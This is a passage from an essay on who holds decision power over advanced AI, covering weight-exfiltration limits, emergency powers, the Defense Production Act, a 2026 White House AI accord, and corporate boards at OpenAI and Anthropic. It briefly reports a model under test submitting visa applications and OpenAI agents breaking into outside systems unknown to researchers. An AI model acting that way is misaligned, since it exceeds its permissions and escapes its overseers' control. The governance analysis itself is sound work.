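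His organisation went further in July 2026 with a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. A supplement, the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, compares ways of running the data centres where companies develop new models. Under the option it recommends, almost all research is public, including the code, but the model weights stay inside the data centres. A cap of about one megabyte per second on outgoing data makes the weights hard to smuggle out. At that rate, sending out a two-terabyte model, an invented but realistic size, would take 23 days even if no other data were sent. A public database would also keep a copy of everything that went out.

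Openness would let competitors and secret projects learn the methods. The plan very roughly estimates that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under full openness, 47% if only people and redacted reports could leave the site, and 14% if researchers and auditors had to stay inside and could send nothing out. The plan says its writers aren't security experts. But the strictest option would also give the rest of the world the least control, because everyone outside would have to trust auditors who couldn't tell them what they had seen.

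Outside auditors of this kind, often called *embedded evaluators*, work inside a company, see its unreleased models and answer to somebody else. They are a compromise for a company that won't publish its research, but their usefulness depends heavily on who picks them, what they may read and whom they may tell. The NSA's inspector general had access to the surveillance programme from August 2002, and his office checked whether the agency was following the programme's rules. In December 2003 he asked to see the legal opinion meant to make those rules lawful, and Addington refused. An evaluator who can test a model but can't see what its owners plan to do with it would be in the same position.

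Kokotajlo admits that even with all his disclosures, "the same tiny group of biased people" would make the decisions. More outsiders would know enough to object, and sooner, but they could stop the group only if a court, legislature or regulator had the power to act on their objections.

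## Do wars and emergencies concentrate decisions, and does the concentration last?

Wars and other emergencies move decisions to a country's *executive*, meaning the president or prime minister and the officials under them. Courts and legislatures that could normally stop a small group then have less time, less information and often less legal power to do so. Much of this concentration ends with the crisis, but some powers and offices remain afterward, especially if nobody has to vote to keep them.

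The most obvious reason wars and emergencies concentrate decisions is the need for speed. A legislature of several hundred people may need days to agree, while an army can cross a border overnight. Governments also can't debate war plans in public without revealing them to the enemy. Armed forces need *unity of command*, in which each unit takes orders from one superior, because carrying out two good plans at once can be worse than carrying out one mediocre plan. Legislatures also can't foresee every crisis, so they write broad powers into law years ahead. The executive can then use these powers immediately, and legislators who object have to organise a majority to stop it.

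None of this settles how many people decide inside the executive.

### Five men in 1916 and five in 1940

When David Lloyd George became British prime minister in December 1916, he replaced a cabinet of more than twenty with a War Cabinet of five. Only one member, Andrew Bonar Law, also ran a major department, so the others could give most of their time to the war. They still depended on people who knew more than they did. Lloyd George doubted the army's plan for a large offensive in Flanders in 1917, but the generals insisted, and the War Cabinet reluctantly let them go ahead with what became the battle of Passchendaele.

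Lloyd George went back to a cabinet of about twenty in the autumn of 1919, a year after the fighting stopped. The secretariat he had set up to record the War Cabinet's decisions survived and grew into today's Cabinet Office.

Winston Churchill also began with a war cabinet of five when he took office on 10 May 1940. The other four members were Neville Chamberlain, Lord Halifax, Clement Attlee and Arthur Greenwood. Churchill made himself minister of defence as well, which on paper gave him more control over the war than Lloyd George ever had, but he nearly lost the most important argument of his first month.

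Between 26 and 28 May 1940, with the British army trapped around Dunkirk, the foreign secretary, Halifax, wanted to find out through Italy what peace terms Hitler might accept. Churchill thought that even asking would destroy Britain's will to fight. He couldn't simply overrule Halifax, because many Conservative MPs still preferred Chamberlain, the party leader, and the government might have fallen if Halifax and Chamberlain had both resigned. Attlee and Greenwood supported Churchill, and Chamberlain gradually came round. On the 28th, Churchill left a War Cabinet meeting, told about 25 other ministers that Britain would fight on, and came back to report that they had cheered him. Halifax then gave up. John Lukacs reconstructs the argument in *Five Days in London, May 1940* (1999).

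Churchill brought more people who agreed with him into the discussion of whether to fight on alone, whereas Attlee later kept reluctant ministers out of the decision on the British bomb. In both cases, the prime minister's control over who took part mattered more than the size of the committee. In his memoirs, Churchill hid how close the argument had been by claiming that whether to fight on alone was never on the War Cabinet's agenda.

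In May 1940, Britain's Parliament took a single day to pass an act that let the government direct almost any person or property. Voters removed Churchill in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, but the identity cards introduced in 1939 lasted until 1952. A leader can lose office long before the state gives up the powers he used.

### Can law bring an emergency to an end?

In *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), the political scientist Clinton Rossiter thought a democracy could concentrate power temporarily and then take it back. His model was ancient Rome, where a consul named a dictator, usually at the Senate's request, for no more than six months. Rossiter concluded that whoever will hold emergency powers should never decide to begin or end the emergency.

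Germany's Weimar constitution broke this rule. Its Article 48 let the president rule by emergency decree. Parliament could revoke his decrees, but he could dissolve parliament. In July 1930 parliament revoked a set of budget decrees, and President Paul von Hindenburg dissolved parliament and reissued the decrees.

Robert Higgs, an economic historian, was less hopeful than Rossiter about getting power back. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), he argued that American government grew in each great crisis and then shrank, but never to the size it would have been without the crisis. Laws remain in force, and the officials and businesses that gained from them resist repeal. For example, Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act for the First World War, and President Franklin Roosevelt used it in peacetime to close the banks in 1933.

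It is hard to know how large the American government would have become without these crises, since governments grew in most rich countries during the twentieth century. Higgs's argument is also about what a government is allowed to do, not how many people make its decisions. A larger state may employ many more people who can obstruct the president.

In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that law barely constrains a modern president, because legislators and judges know too little and act too late. They believe public opinion, elections and his need to be trusted constrain him instead.

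Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952 is one case against Posner and Vermeule. He seized them during the Korean War to prevent a strike, but the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no authority to do so, and he gave them back at once. Posner and Vermeule could reply that Truman was already very unpopular and would have lost a lot of support by defying the Court. That may be right, but the ruling still determined what would lose him support. The same applies to the legal objections that made President Bush change the surveillance programme in 2004.

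Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) making states of emergency harder to extend the longer they last. The executive could act alone for a week or two. After that, a majority of the legislature would have to vote to continue the emergency for about two months. The required vote would rise to 60% for the next two months, 70% for the two after that, and 80% from then on. South Africa's constitution has a milder version that requires 60% for every extension after the first.

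Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president can declare an emergency and renew it every year. Since a 1983 Supreme Court decision on similar laws, Congress has in practice been able to end an emergency only through a resolution that the president can veto. In 2019 both chambers voted to end the emergency that President Donald Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. He vetoed the resolution, and the House fell short of the two-thirds majority needed to override him.

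If all 435 members of the House voted under Ackerman's rule, 88 of them could end an old emergency. Ending one over a president's veto takes 290 representatives and 67 of the 100 senators.

Ackerman's scheme depends on legislators knowing the facts, so he also wanted opposition parties to have a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency. The scheme can't help if the executive makes an irreversible decision before the first vote. It may also fail against a government with a huge majority, which could put the emergency powers into ordinary law. But a quick vote can matter, as it did in December 2024, when South Korea's legislature voted against martial law within hours of its declaration.

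### What the statistics can and can't show

Using data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016, Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney found in *Autocratization by Decree* (2021) that a democracy was 75% more likely to decline under a state of emergency. If, for example, a hypothetical democracy had a 4% chance of starting to decline in an ordinary year, it would have a 7% chance in an emergency year, and most emergencies would still pass without a decline.

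About nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt scored these on matters such as who may declare an emergency, who must approve it and which rights the executive may then suspend. In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), they report that the more advantages a constitution gave the executive, the more people died in natural disasters of a given severity. If concentrated power helped governments respond quickly, it should have reduced deaths. They think the most plausible explanation for the additional deaths is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power.

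Neither study randomly assigned emergencies or constitutions to countries, so both are subject to *confounding*, in which something else causes both of the things that seem connected. A president who already wants to weaken the courts has more reason to declare an emergency. Democracy might then have declined without the declaration, and the 75% would exaggerate the declaration's effect. A civil war or an economic collapse could also cause both the declaration and the decline. Using natural disasters partly avoids this problem, because presidents can't cause earthquakes. But countries don't get their constitutions at random either. A country with a long history of strong presidents and poor public services might have both a permissive constitution and many deaths.

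COVID-19 gave nearly every government a reason to claim emergency powers at about the same time, which removes some of the confounding, though governments still chose how to respond. Sarah Engler and colleagues compared 34 European countries in *Democracy in Times of the Pandemic* (2021) and found that those with stronger protections for democracy before the pandemic were more reluctant to impose restrictions. This fits the sceptical view that a government's existing character shapes how it uses emergency powers.

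In *Pandemic Backsliding* (2021), Amanda Edgell and colleagues tracked violations of democratic standards in 144 countries from March to December 2020. These violations included emergency measures without a time limit and restrictions on the legislature. They found no sign that countries with more violations had fewer deaths. In *The Bound Executive* (2021), titled in reply to Posner and Vermeule, Tom Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg surveyed countries worldwide and found, more reassuringly, that courts, legislatures and regional governments had often restrained national leaders during the pandemic.

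These studies mostly cover the pandemic's first year, so they are better evidence on how governments took powers than on whether they kept them. The outcome varied by country. Most of Britain's temporary powers under its Coronavirus Act lapsed after two years, as the act required. Congress and President Joe Biden ended the American national emergency in April 2023. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's government ruled by decree during the pandemic, and in May 2022 it kept the legal power to do so by declaring a new emergency, citing the war in Ukraine.

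### The Defense Production Act

A president who wanted to bring American AI development under one government project might not need a new law. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to make industry supply the armed forces. The president can use its main powers over contracts without declaring an emergency. Grabow (2026) writes in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, that presidents of both parties have turned the act into a general tool for intervening in the economy, under an ever wider definition of national defence. This is close to what Higgs would have predicted.

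*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a route to a centralised project. The president can make companies accept contracts needed for national defence and can control how scarce materials, services and facilities are distributed. He could therefore order AI companies to work for the project and reserve the chips and data centres for it, leaving nobody else with enough computing power to train a leading model. Shareholders would still own the companies, but the chief executives would carry out decisions more than make them.

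Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a literal reading of the act seems to allow this, but notes that people dispute whether it would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. The steel case is a reason for doubt. However, Truman claimed a power that no statute gave him, while a president using this act could cite its text.

The known uses of the Defense Production Act for AI have so far been much smaller. In January 2024 the Biden administration used the act to make AI companies report their safety tests to the government (Boak 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). Trump revoked the executive order behind the requirement a year later.

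The act might also work as a threat. After Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia in November 2026, the Washington Post reported that Pentagon leaders had discussed using it to press the board to take him back. The act doesn't let a president choose a company's chief executive, but one official told the Post that the government could make Nvidia shift production to military projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law*. The sources were anonymous, and Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act* quotes a Pentagon official who said the conversations never happened. Neither Trump's own lobbying of the board nor Huang's return to the job is disputed.

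Other recent cases suggest that the administration doesn't always wait for clear legal authority. *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes* (Press, 2026) argues that the Pentagon has never stated a legal basis for buying shares in important suppliers, and that the likely justifications don't hold up. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes an unpublished government framework for AI models that works as a licensing system, though it isn't called one. Outsiders don't know which models the framework covers or who may read it, so they can't easily challenge it.

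For a centralised project, Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to create a board of technical experts whose approval the project would need before it trained a new model or gave its systems wider permissions. This would add a veto that the president couldn't get round simply by keeping the board uninformed. She also suggests copying an American system for urgent intelligence, which in its first year cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under an hour. Faster warnings would reduce the number of decisions that fall to whoever is on duty, but would also make it easier for a president to decide before anyone else knew.

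### The accord and the task force

In September 2026 Trump chose a much looser arrangement for AI companies. On the 29th, he and six company leaders signed a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses his preferred term for artificial intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and self-policing. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) likewise describes internal controls, audits and board oversight.

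The accord gives almost all the work to the companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists what each has to do:

- Monitor its models during training and use, and keep them from hacking into other systems.
- Give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work.
- Have an external auditor or evaluator check them too.
- Have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

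The government doesn't appoint a common auditor, and the accord doesn't prescribe a single testing method. An auditor that finds a serious fault can report it to the committee but can't stop a release. The committee might be able to stop a release if its directors refuse to treat a problem as fixed, but that would depend on each company's rules. So under the accord more people know about the dangers, but it doesn't clearly add anyone who can veto a decision.

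Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the vice-chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice-President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

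A State Department spokesman said the task force first acted after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification. On 15 October, the task force held its first official meeting and adopted its charter, which gave it 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). If the count began that day, the deadline is 12 February 2027.

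*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a group on the accord, while Michael builds a system for companies to report incidents. The president's science advisers are to write a report on AI risks. The White House mentioned no discussion of new laws or rules in its account of the meeting, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. However, the charter reportedly includes the question of whether the law should require companies to report breaches.

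In November the Justice Department announced its own AI task force, which will be its main contact with Clayton's task force. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, federal prosecutors should notify the department's task force, when asked, before they open an AI investigation or bring charges. That could give a few officials in Washington earlier influence over cases that separate offices would otherwise handle alone.

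On 3 December members of Clayton's task force met the accord's six signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a process for their controls by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and "will aim" for their board committees to meet by then.

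Both arrangements came from the White House without a vote in Congress, so a president could replace them the same way, though neither is an emergency power or gives the government control of a model. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the federal government must treat the security of the leading AI companies as a national security responsibility instead of leaving it to the companies. If a theft or an attack persuaded a president to act on that argument, the president could already use the Defense Production Act, but the board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would still need an act of Congress.

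## Does a company's chief executive or its board decide?

A company's board of directors can usually appoint the chief executive, set her pay, refuse large deals and dismiss her, but in practice she makes most of the decisions. The board's main power is to replace her, and boards usually do so only after several years of poor results. This delay matters for AI because the White House accord relies on board committees to make companies fix safety problems. OpenAI's board acted fast in November 2023, when four directors dismissed Sam Altman, but he was back within five days.

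### What directors do with their powers

Most directors have other jobs and meet only a few times a year. They read papers that managers wrote and follow an agenda that was set with help from the chief executive, who in many American companies also chairs the board. Directors are therefore often like the uninformed superior in Aghion and Tirole's model.

Myles Mace, a Harvard Business School professor, interviewed directors and executives for *Directors: Myth and Reality* (1971). According to Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach's summary in *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance* (2008), he concluded that directors gave advice, provided some discipline, and acted in a crisis if the company needed a new chief executive. The discipline came largely from chief executives knowing that they would have to face a room of their peers from time to time.

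Directors describe a bigger role for themselves, but more in setting strategy than in overseeing managers. In a questionnaire by Ada Demb and Friedrich Neubauer, published in 1992, 75% said they set strategy or overall direction. Only 45% said they oversaw top management, and 26% said they hired and fired it. They may have exaggerated their part in strategy, but they had little reason to play down their oversight. Few of the respondents were American, and boards everywhere may have become tougher since. In the United States, dismissals of chief executives became more common between 1971 and 1994.

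Directors who suspect that something is wrong also have a reason to keep quiet. In a 1998 model by the economist Vincent Warther, each director privately forms a good or bad impression of the chief executive. A director who voices a bad impression risks losing his seat if the others disagree. A whole board could therefore doubt the chief executive without anyone saying so.

### Who chooses the directors

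Shareholders elect directors, but they almost always approve the company's candidates, so choosing the candidates matters more than the vote. Shivdasani and Yermack (1999), in *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members*, compared companies where the chief executive helped choose candidates with companies where she didn't. They counted her as involved if she sat on the nominating committee or if the company had no such committee. Companies with an involved chief executive appointed fewer independent outsiders and more outsiders with conflicts of interest. When they appointed an independent director, the share price reacted less favourably, which suggests that investors doubted the director's independence.

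*Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 1998) offers an explanation of why directors might let the chief executive they supervise influence who joins the board. It models the choice of directors as a bargain. The board judges the chief executive's ability from the company's first results. If she has done badly, the board can replace her. If she has done well, she is hard to replace and can ask for something in return for staying. She wants higher pay and directors who will monitor her less closely, since closer scrutiny can only make her dismissal more likely.

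The directors give way more readily on scrutiny than on pay. They already think they are monitoring the chief executive about the right amount, so they see little harm in monitoring her slightly less, while every extra dollar of pay costs a full dollar. Suppose, for illustration, that the harm from lax monitoring grows with the square of the change. One step away from the ideal then does 1 unit of harm and ten steps do 100, so the first few concessions do little harm. A successful chief executive therefore ends up with a more lenient board, while an unsuccessful one still faces a board that can dismiss her.

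Later studies partly support this model. Adams and colleagues cite evidence that boards are less independent when the chief executive has served longer or owns more shares, though another study found no significant link with length of service. If the model is right, it is bad news for AI, because the success of the chief executive with the most capable AI systems will probably have already made her board lenient.

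American stock exchanges tightened their rules after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, which sharply reduced the chief executive's direct role in nominating directors but didn't end her influence. Companies are required to disclose who first recommended each new independent director. In *Searching for Directors*, Ferri, Ou and Wang (2025) looked for this information on 20,746 directors appointed between 2010 and 2019 and found it for only 5,590. Search firms had recommended 42% of those, existing independent directors 29%, and the chief executive or other executives 20%.

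Companies would rather disclose that a search firm recommended a director than that the chief executive recommended a friend, so the true share recommended by executives is probably above 20%. Even among the directors whom search firms recommended, about a quarter already had a direct connection to someone on the board, and in 70% of those cases that person was the chief executive. Shareholders later voted more often against the directors whom chief executives had recommended, which Ferri and colleagues take as a sign that those directors sided with management.

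### Directors who arrive after the chief executive

Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, used a simpler measure, counting directors as *co-opted* if they joined after the current chief executive took office. In their study of about 1,500 large and medium-sized American companies from 1996 to 2010, 69% of directors on the average board were formally independent, but 47% were co-opted.

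A board that does its job should be more likely to force out a chief executive when the company's shares do badly. Coles and colleagues found that this link weakened by almost two-thirds when the share of co-opted directors rose by one standard deviation, or 32 percentage points. The link nearly vanished when every director was co-opted. The proportion of formally independent directors made no clear difference. Chief executives with more co-opted boards also earned more, but their pay did not depend more on results.

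Part of this could reflect time in office, since a good chief executive stays longer and so outlasts more of the directors who hired her. The result held when Coles and colleagues removed the effect of tenure, but they used a crude measure of forced departures, counting any departure by a chief executive under 60. The finding is about whether dismissals follow poor results. Their estimates don't show that co-opted boards force out fewer chief executives overall and, if anything, suggest that they force out more.

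Reforms meant to make boards independent may have made this problem worse. Companies without a majority of independent directors had to appoint new ones, who therefore arrived after the chief executive. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions* (2025), the number of co-opted directors in American companies has been rising since 2002.

### How often boards dismiss anyone

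Boards of America's 500 largest companies dismiss about 2% of their chief executives each year, the finance professor Lucian Taylor told The Fiscal Times (*The Cost of Entrenchment*, 2011). He said nobody had a benchmark for whether that was too few, so he built one. In his model, a board learns about the chief executive's ability from the company's results and replaces her when a successor looks better by more than the cost of the change. He then calculated how high that cost would have to be to explain why dismissals are so rare.

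Taylor (2010), in *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, estimated that the average company's board acts as if firing the chief executive would cost shareholders at least $200 million. He concluded that this figure mostly reflected *entrenchment*, meaning that boards kept chief executives whom shareholders would have been better off without, and that only a small part was a real cost to shareholders, such as severance pay. In his model, removing the entrenchment would raise the company's value by 3%. He noted that shareholders might still accept a friendly board when hiring a chief executive, because a talented candidate might refuse the job without one.

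The best evidence against passive boards casts doubt on the 2% figure. Companies rarely admit that they have dismissed a chief executive, so researchers guess from the executive's age, the timing of the announcement and press reports. They typically class 13% to 21% of departures as forced. Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, instead estimated how many departures would not have happened if the company had done well, using 2,727 departures from 2,977 companies between 1993 and 2011.

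In the best-performing tenth of cases, about 8% of chief executives left each year. Jenter and Lewellen assumed that these people would have left anyway, for reasons such as age or illness. In the worst-performing tenth, about 18% left, and Jenter and Lewellen attributed the difference to poor performance. Using this method across all companies, they estimated that 4.4% of chief executives had performance-related departures each year, which is 38% of the 11.7% who left for any reason. A second method, which allows for some performance-related departures even among the best companies, gave 55%.

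These figures include chief executives who left voluntarily, so they don't show how many boards forced anyone out. But departures that seemed voluntary were about twice as common in the worst-performing companies as in the best, and directors very likely had a part in some of them. The 2% figure therefore probably makes boards look a good deal more passive than they are.

Dismissing chief executives for poor performance doesn't make boards a strong check on the use of AI. Jenter and Lewellen found that departures depended on performance over the latest three or four years, which is far too slow to affect a decision about whether to release a model next week. They also measured performance by share returns. A board that reliably dismisses chief executives who lose money might never object to a dangerous release that is highly profitable.

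### The five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's board had unusually strong formal powers in 2023. It was the board of a non-profit that controlled the commercial company, its legal duty was to the non-profit's mission and not to investors, and investors could not vote on its members. Altman couldn't use shares to outvote the directors, because he held none directly.

Three members had left the board earlier that year without being replaced, leaving six members. They were Altman, Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. They said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to the company, learned of the decision minutes before the public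 did.

Sutskever described the preparations under oath in October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. At the outside directors' request, he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He sent it in a form that would delete itself, because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would find a way to stop them. Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly to Altman.

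The testimony closely fits the research on boards. The chief executive's opponents waited until the departure of three directors had changed the majority. The testimony also shows how much the outside directors depended on executives for information. Most of the screenshots in the memo came from the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and Sutskever admitted that he hadn't checked some of the claims with the people they concerned. Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had been released.

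Investors almost immediately pressed for Altman's return, and by Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to him, Brockman and any colleagues who followed. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. The signers included Murati and Sutskever, the two executives behind the board's case. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former treasury secretary.

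The four directors who dismissed Altman had the formal authority to do so, but the staff in effect vetoed their decision. The staff's threat to leave was believable because Microsoft's offer gave them all somewhere to go together. Michels would have recognised the method from the Italian socialist deputies, who resigned and returned with their seats secure. Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion and that might have collapsed without Altman. The letter is therefore poor evidence of how many of them thought the directors were wrong about him.

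The board might have kept some of the staff on its side if it had published its evidence on the Friday, though that would also have exposed its sources. Sutskever testified that he hadn't expected the staff to feel strongly either way. A law firm's review for the new board later found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal. According to OpenAI's summary of the review, the board dismissed Altman because of a loss of trust, not because of concerns about the safety of the company's products.

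The defeat was also incomplete, because Altman had to accept that review and didn't regain a seat on the board until March 2024. Sutskever also testified that the directors had discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend, which would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge. The merger didn't happen, but for a few days four people had the legal power to try to merge two leading AI companies.

### Who can now stop a release at OpenAI

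OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. According to ITPro's *OpenAI says it's charting a "path to AGI"*, its first leaders included Altman and the directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. The chief executive was therefore helping to lead the committee meant to oversee his own company's safety decisions. He left it that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

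The committee has since gained a clearer veto. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that the committee would remain part of the non-profit and could require safeguards, up to halting a release. This is a stronger power than reviewing the chief executive's decisions after they are made. OpenAI named four members in 2024 and another joined in September 2026, so the committee has five members if nobody has left. If it decides by majority, three people can stop a release.

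The committee has the final decision on releases such as that of GPT-6 Astra, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by InfoCom. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, announced that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model two days later, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections.

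If that is right, the committee allowed Astra's release. But it could have done so after questioning the company hard for weeks or without reading what it signed. A release that the committee blocked or delayed against the chief executive's wishes would be much better evidence of a working veto. That autumn OpenAI did shelve the planned release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, but this doesn't show that the committee was responsible.

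The new member is Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI until 2021 and helped invent the method of training language models on human feedback. He can judge technical claims that most directors would have to take on trust. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) writes that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry is on track to make the risk of losing control of AI acceptably low. He also thinks the world should judge AI companies by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

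Christiano is co-opted by Coles and colleagues' definition because he joined the board after Altman became chief executive, as did everyone else named to the committee except D'Angelo. But his statement doesn't read like a loyalist's, and the measure, which works as an average across thousands of boards, can easily be wrong about one director. His formal position is a bigger limitation. According to Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, he is only a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI's commercial arm.

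The committee's veto also covers only releases. Raj mentions a series of incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into outside computer systems without the company's own researchers knowing. Nobody had asked the committee to approve those attacks, and it couldn't have refused them when even the researchers were unaware of them.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic tried to solve the problem of who chooses the directors by creating the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. The trust holds a special class of shares that at first let it elect one of Anthropic's five directors. The proportion it could elect was due to grow to a majority, which it reached in 2026. Christiano was one of the first trustees and left for a government post in 2024.

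The arrangement removes the chief executive's bargaining power over most appointments, at least formally, but it works slowly. Trustees who disliked a decision would normally have to persuade the directors they had elected, or wait to elect others, and those directors would then have to overrule or dismiss the chief executive. The trust has a direct say over a model's release only when the case for releasing it relies heavily on competitors' models already being dangerous.

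Anthropic has said that a large enough supermajority of its stockholders could also change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety commitments, complained in 2024 that the company hadn't published the size of that majority, so outsiders couldn't tell how much power the trust had. If investors and staff turned against Anthropic's directors, as OpenAI's did in 2023, the trust could appoint new directors but couldn't make anyone stay.

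Meta's board cannot credibly threaten to dismiss Mark Zuckerberg, because his roughly 13% of the shares carry about 61% of the votes, which lets him replace any director who opposes him.

### When a board can really say no

A board may be able to hold back a release even in a company where it couldn't replace the chief executive. To replace Altman, OpenAI's directors needed hundreds of employees to keep working under someone else. Holding back a release only requires a few engineers not to ship it, and staff are less likely to resign over a two-month delay than over the loss of their leader. The power to delay releases is still safer if the chief executive can't remove the directors who use it.

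What happens when the board does nothing matters even more. If the chief executive can act unless directors object, she gains by keeping them uninformed. If she needs their approval first, she can't act until they vote, so she has to bring them the facts. In the invented company's secret counter-attack, a rule requiring three directors to approve any attack on outside computers would have let each engineer know that the order was invalid without those three names, though it wouldn't have physically stopped them.

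## Does a multinational body spread control among more people?

A multinational body usually adds only a few people to a decision, most of them heads of government. They can still be a stronger check than company directors, because a president can't dismiss another country's prime minister. But their consent matters much less if the strongest member can act without them, or if a few officials settle everything before the members meet.

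### Six countries with the power of fewer than five

*Voting power* is how often a member's vote changes the result, which can be very different from its share of the votes. A common measure is the *Banzhaf index*. A member has a *swing* in every group that could pass a proposal but would fail if that member left, and its index is its share of all the members' swings. *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (2025) classes the index as a measure of influence over outcomes, which is what matters here.

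The standard example is the Council of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union. From 1958 to 1972, France, Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands 2 each, and Luxembourg 1. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes to pass. *Power Indices and minimal winning Coalitions* (2008) lists the four smallest groups that could reach 12: the three large countries, or any two of them with both Belgium and the Netherlands.

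Luxembourg isn't in any of the four. Its single vote could matter only if the other supporters had exactly 11 votes, which was impossible because every other country had an even number, as *Key drivers of EU budget allocation* (2015) points out.

Without Luxembourg, seven groups of the other five countries can pass a proposal. France is essential to five of them. Of the other two, one doesn't include France, and the other contains all five countries and would still have 12 votes without it. Belgium is essential only to the three groups made up of two large countries and both medium ones. Luxembourg can be added to any of these groups, so the numbers double to 10 swings for France and 6 for Belgium.

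| Country | Votes | Share of votes | Swings | Share of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy (each) | 4 | 23.5% | 10 | 23.8% |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 2 | 11.8% | 6 | 14.3% |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 5.9% | 0 | 0% |

The effective number of members is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of the countries' shares of power. Six equal members would give 6, and one all-powerful member would give 1. The 1958 Council, which had six members, gives 4.7, so its power was as concentrated as if it had fewer than five equal members.

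The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, but among real governments some combinations are more likely than others. Luxembourg also had more power than its score of zero suggests. When a proposal hadn't come from the European Commission, the 12 votes had to come from at least four countries, so Luxembourg could be the fourth country needed. After a French boycott in 1965, if a country said a vital interest was at stake, the members usually kept negotiating until everyone agreed, which gave even Luxembourg something close to a veto.

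The sociologist James Coleman distinguished the power to stop a decision from the power to bring one about. *Voting in the European Union* counts 64 possible groups of members, 14 of which have enough votes to pass a decision. France could make 10 of those 14 groups (71%) lose by leaving, but it could make only 10 of the 50 losing groups (20%) win by joining. Multinational bodies tend to give their members more power to stop decisions than to bring them about.

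### The American veto at the IMF

At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, the United States has about 16.5% of the votes. The most important decisions need 85%. According to the IMF (2016), these include selling gold and changing members' *quotas*, the contributions on which most of their votes depend. The United States is the only country that can block such a decision alone, though several others could do so together.

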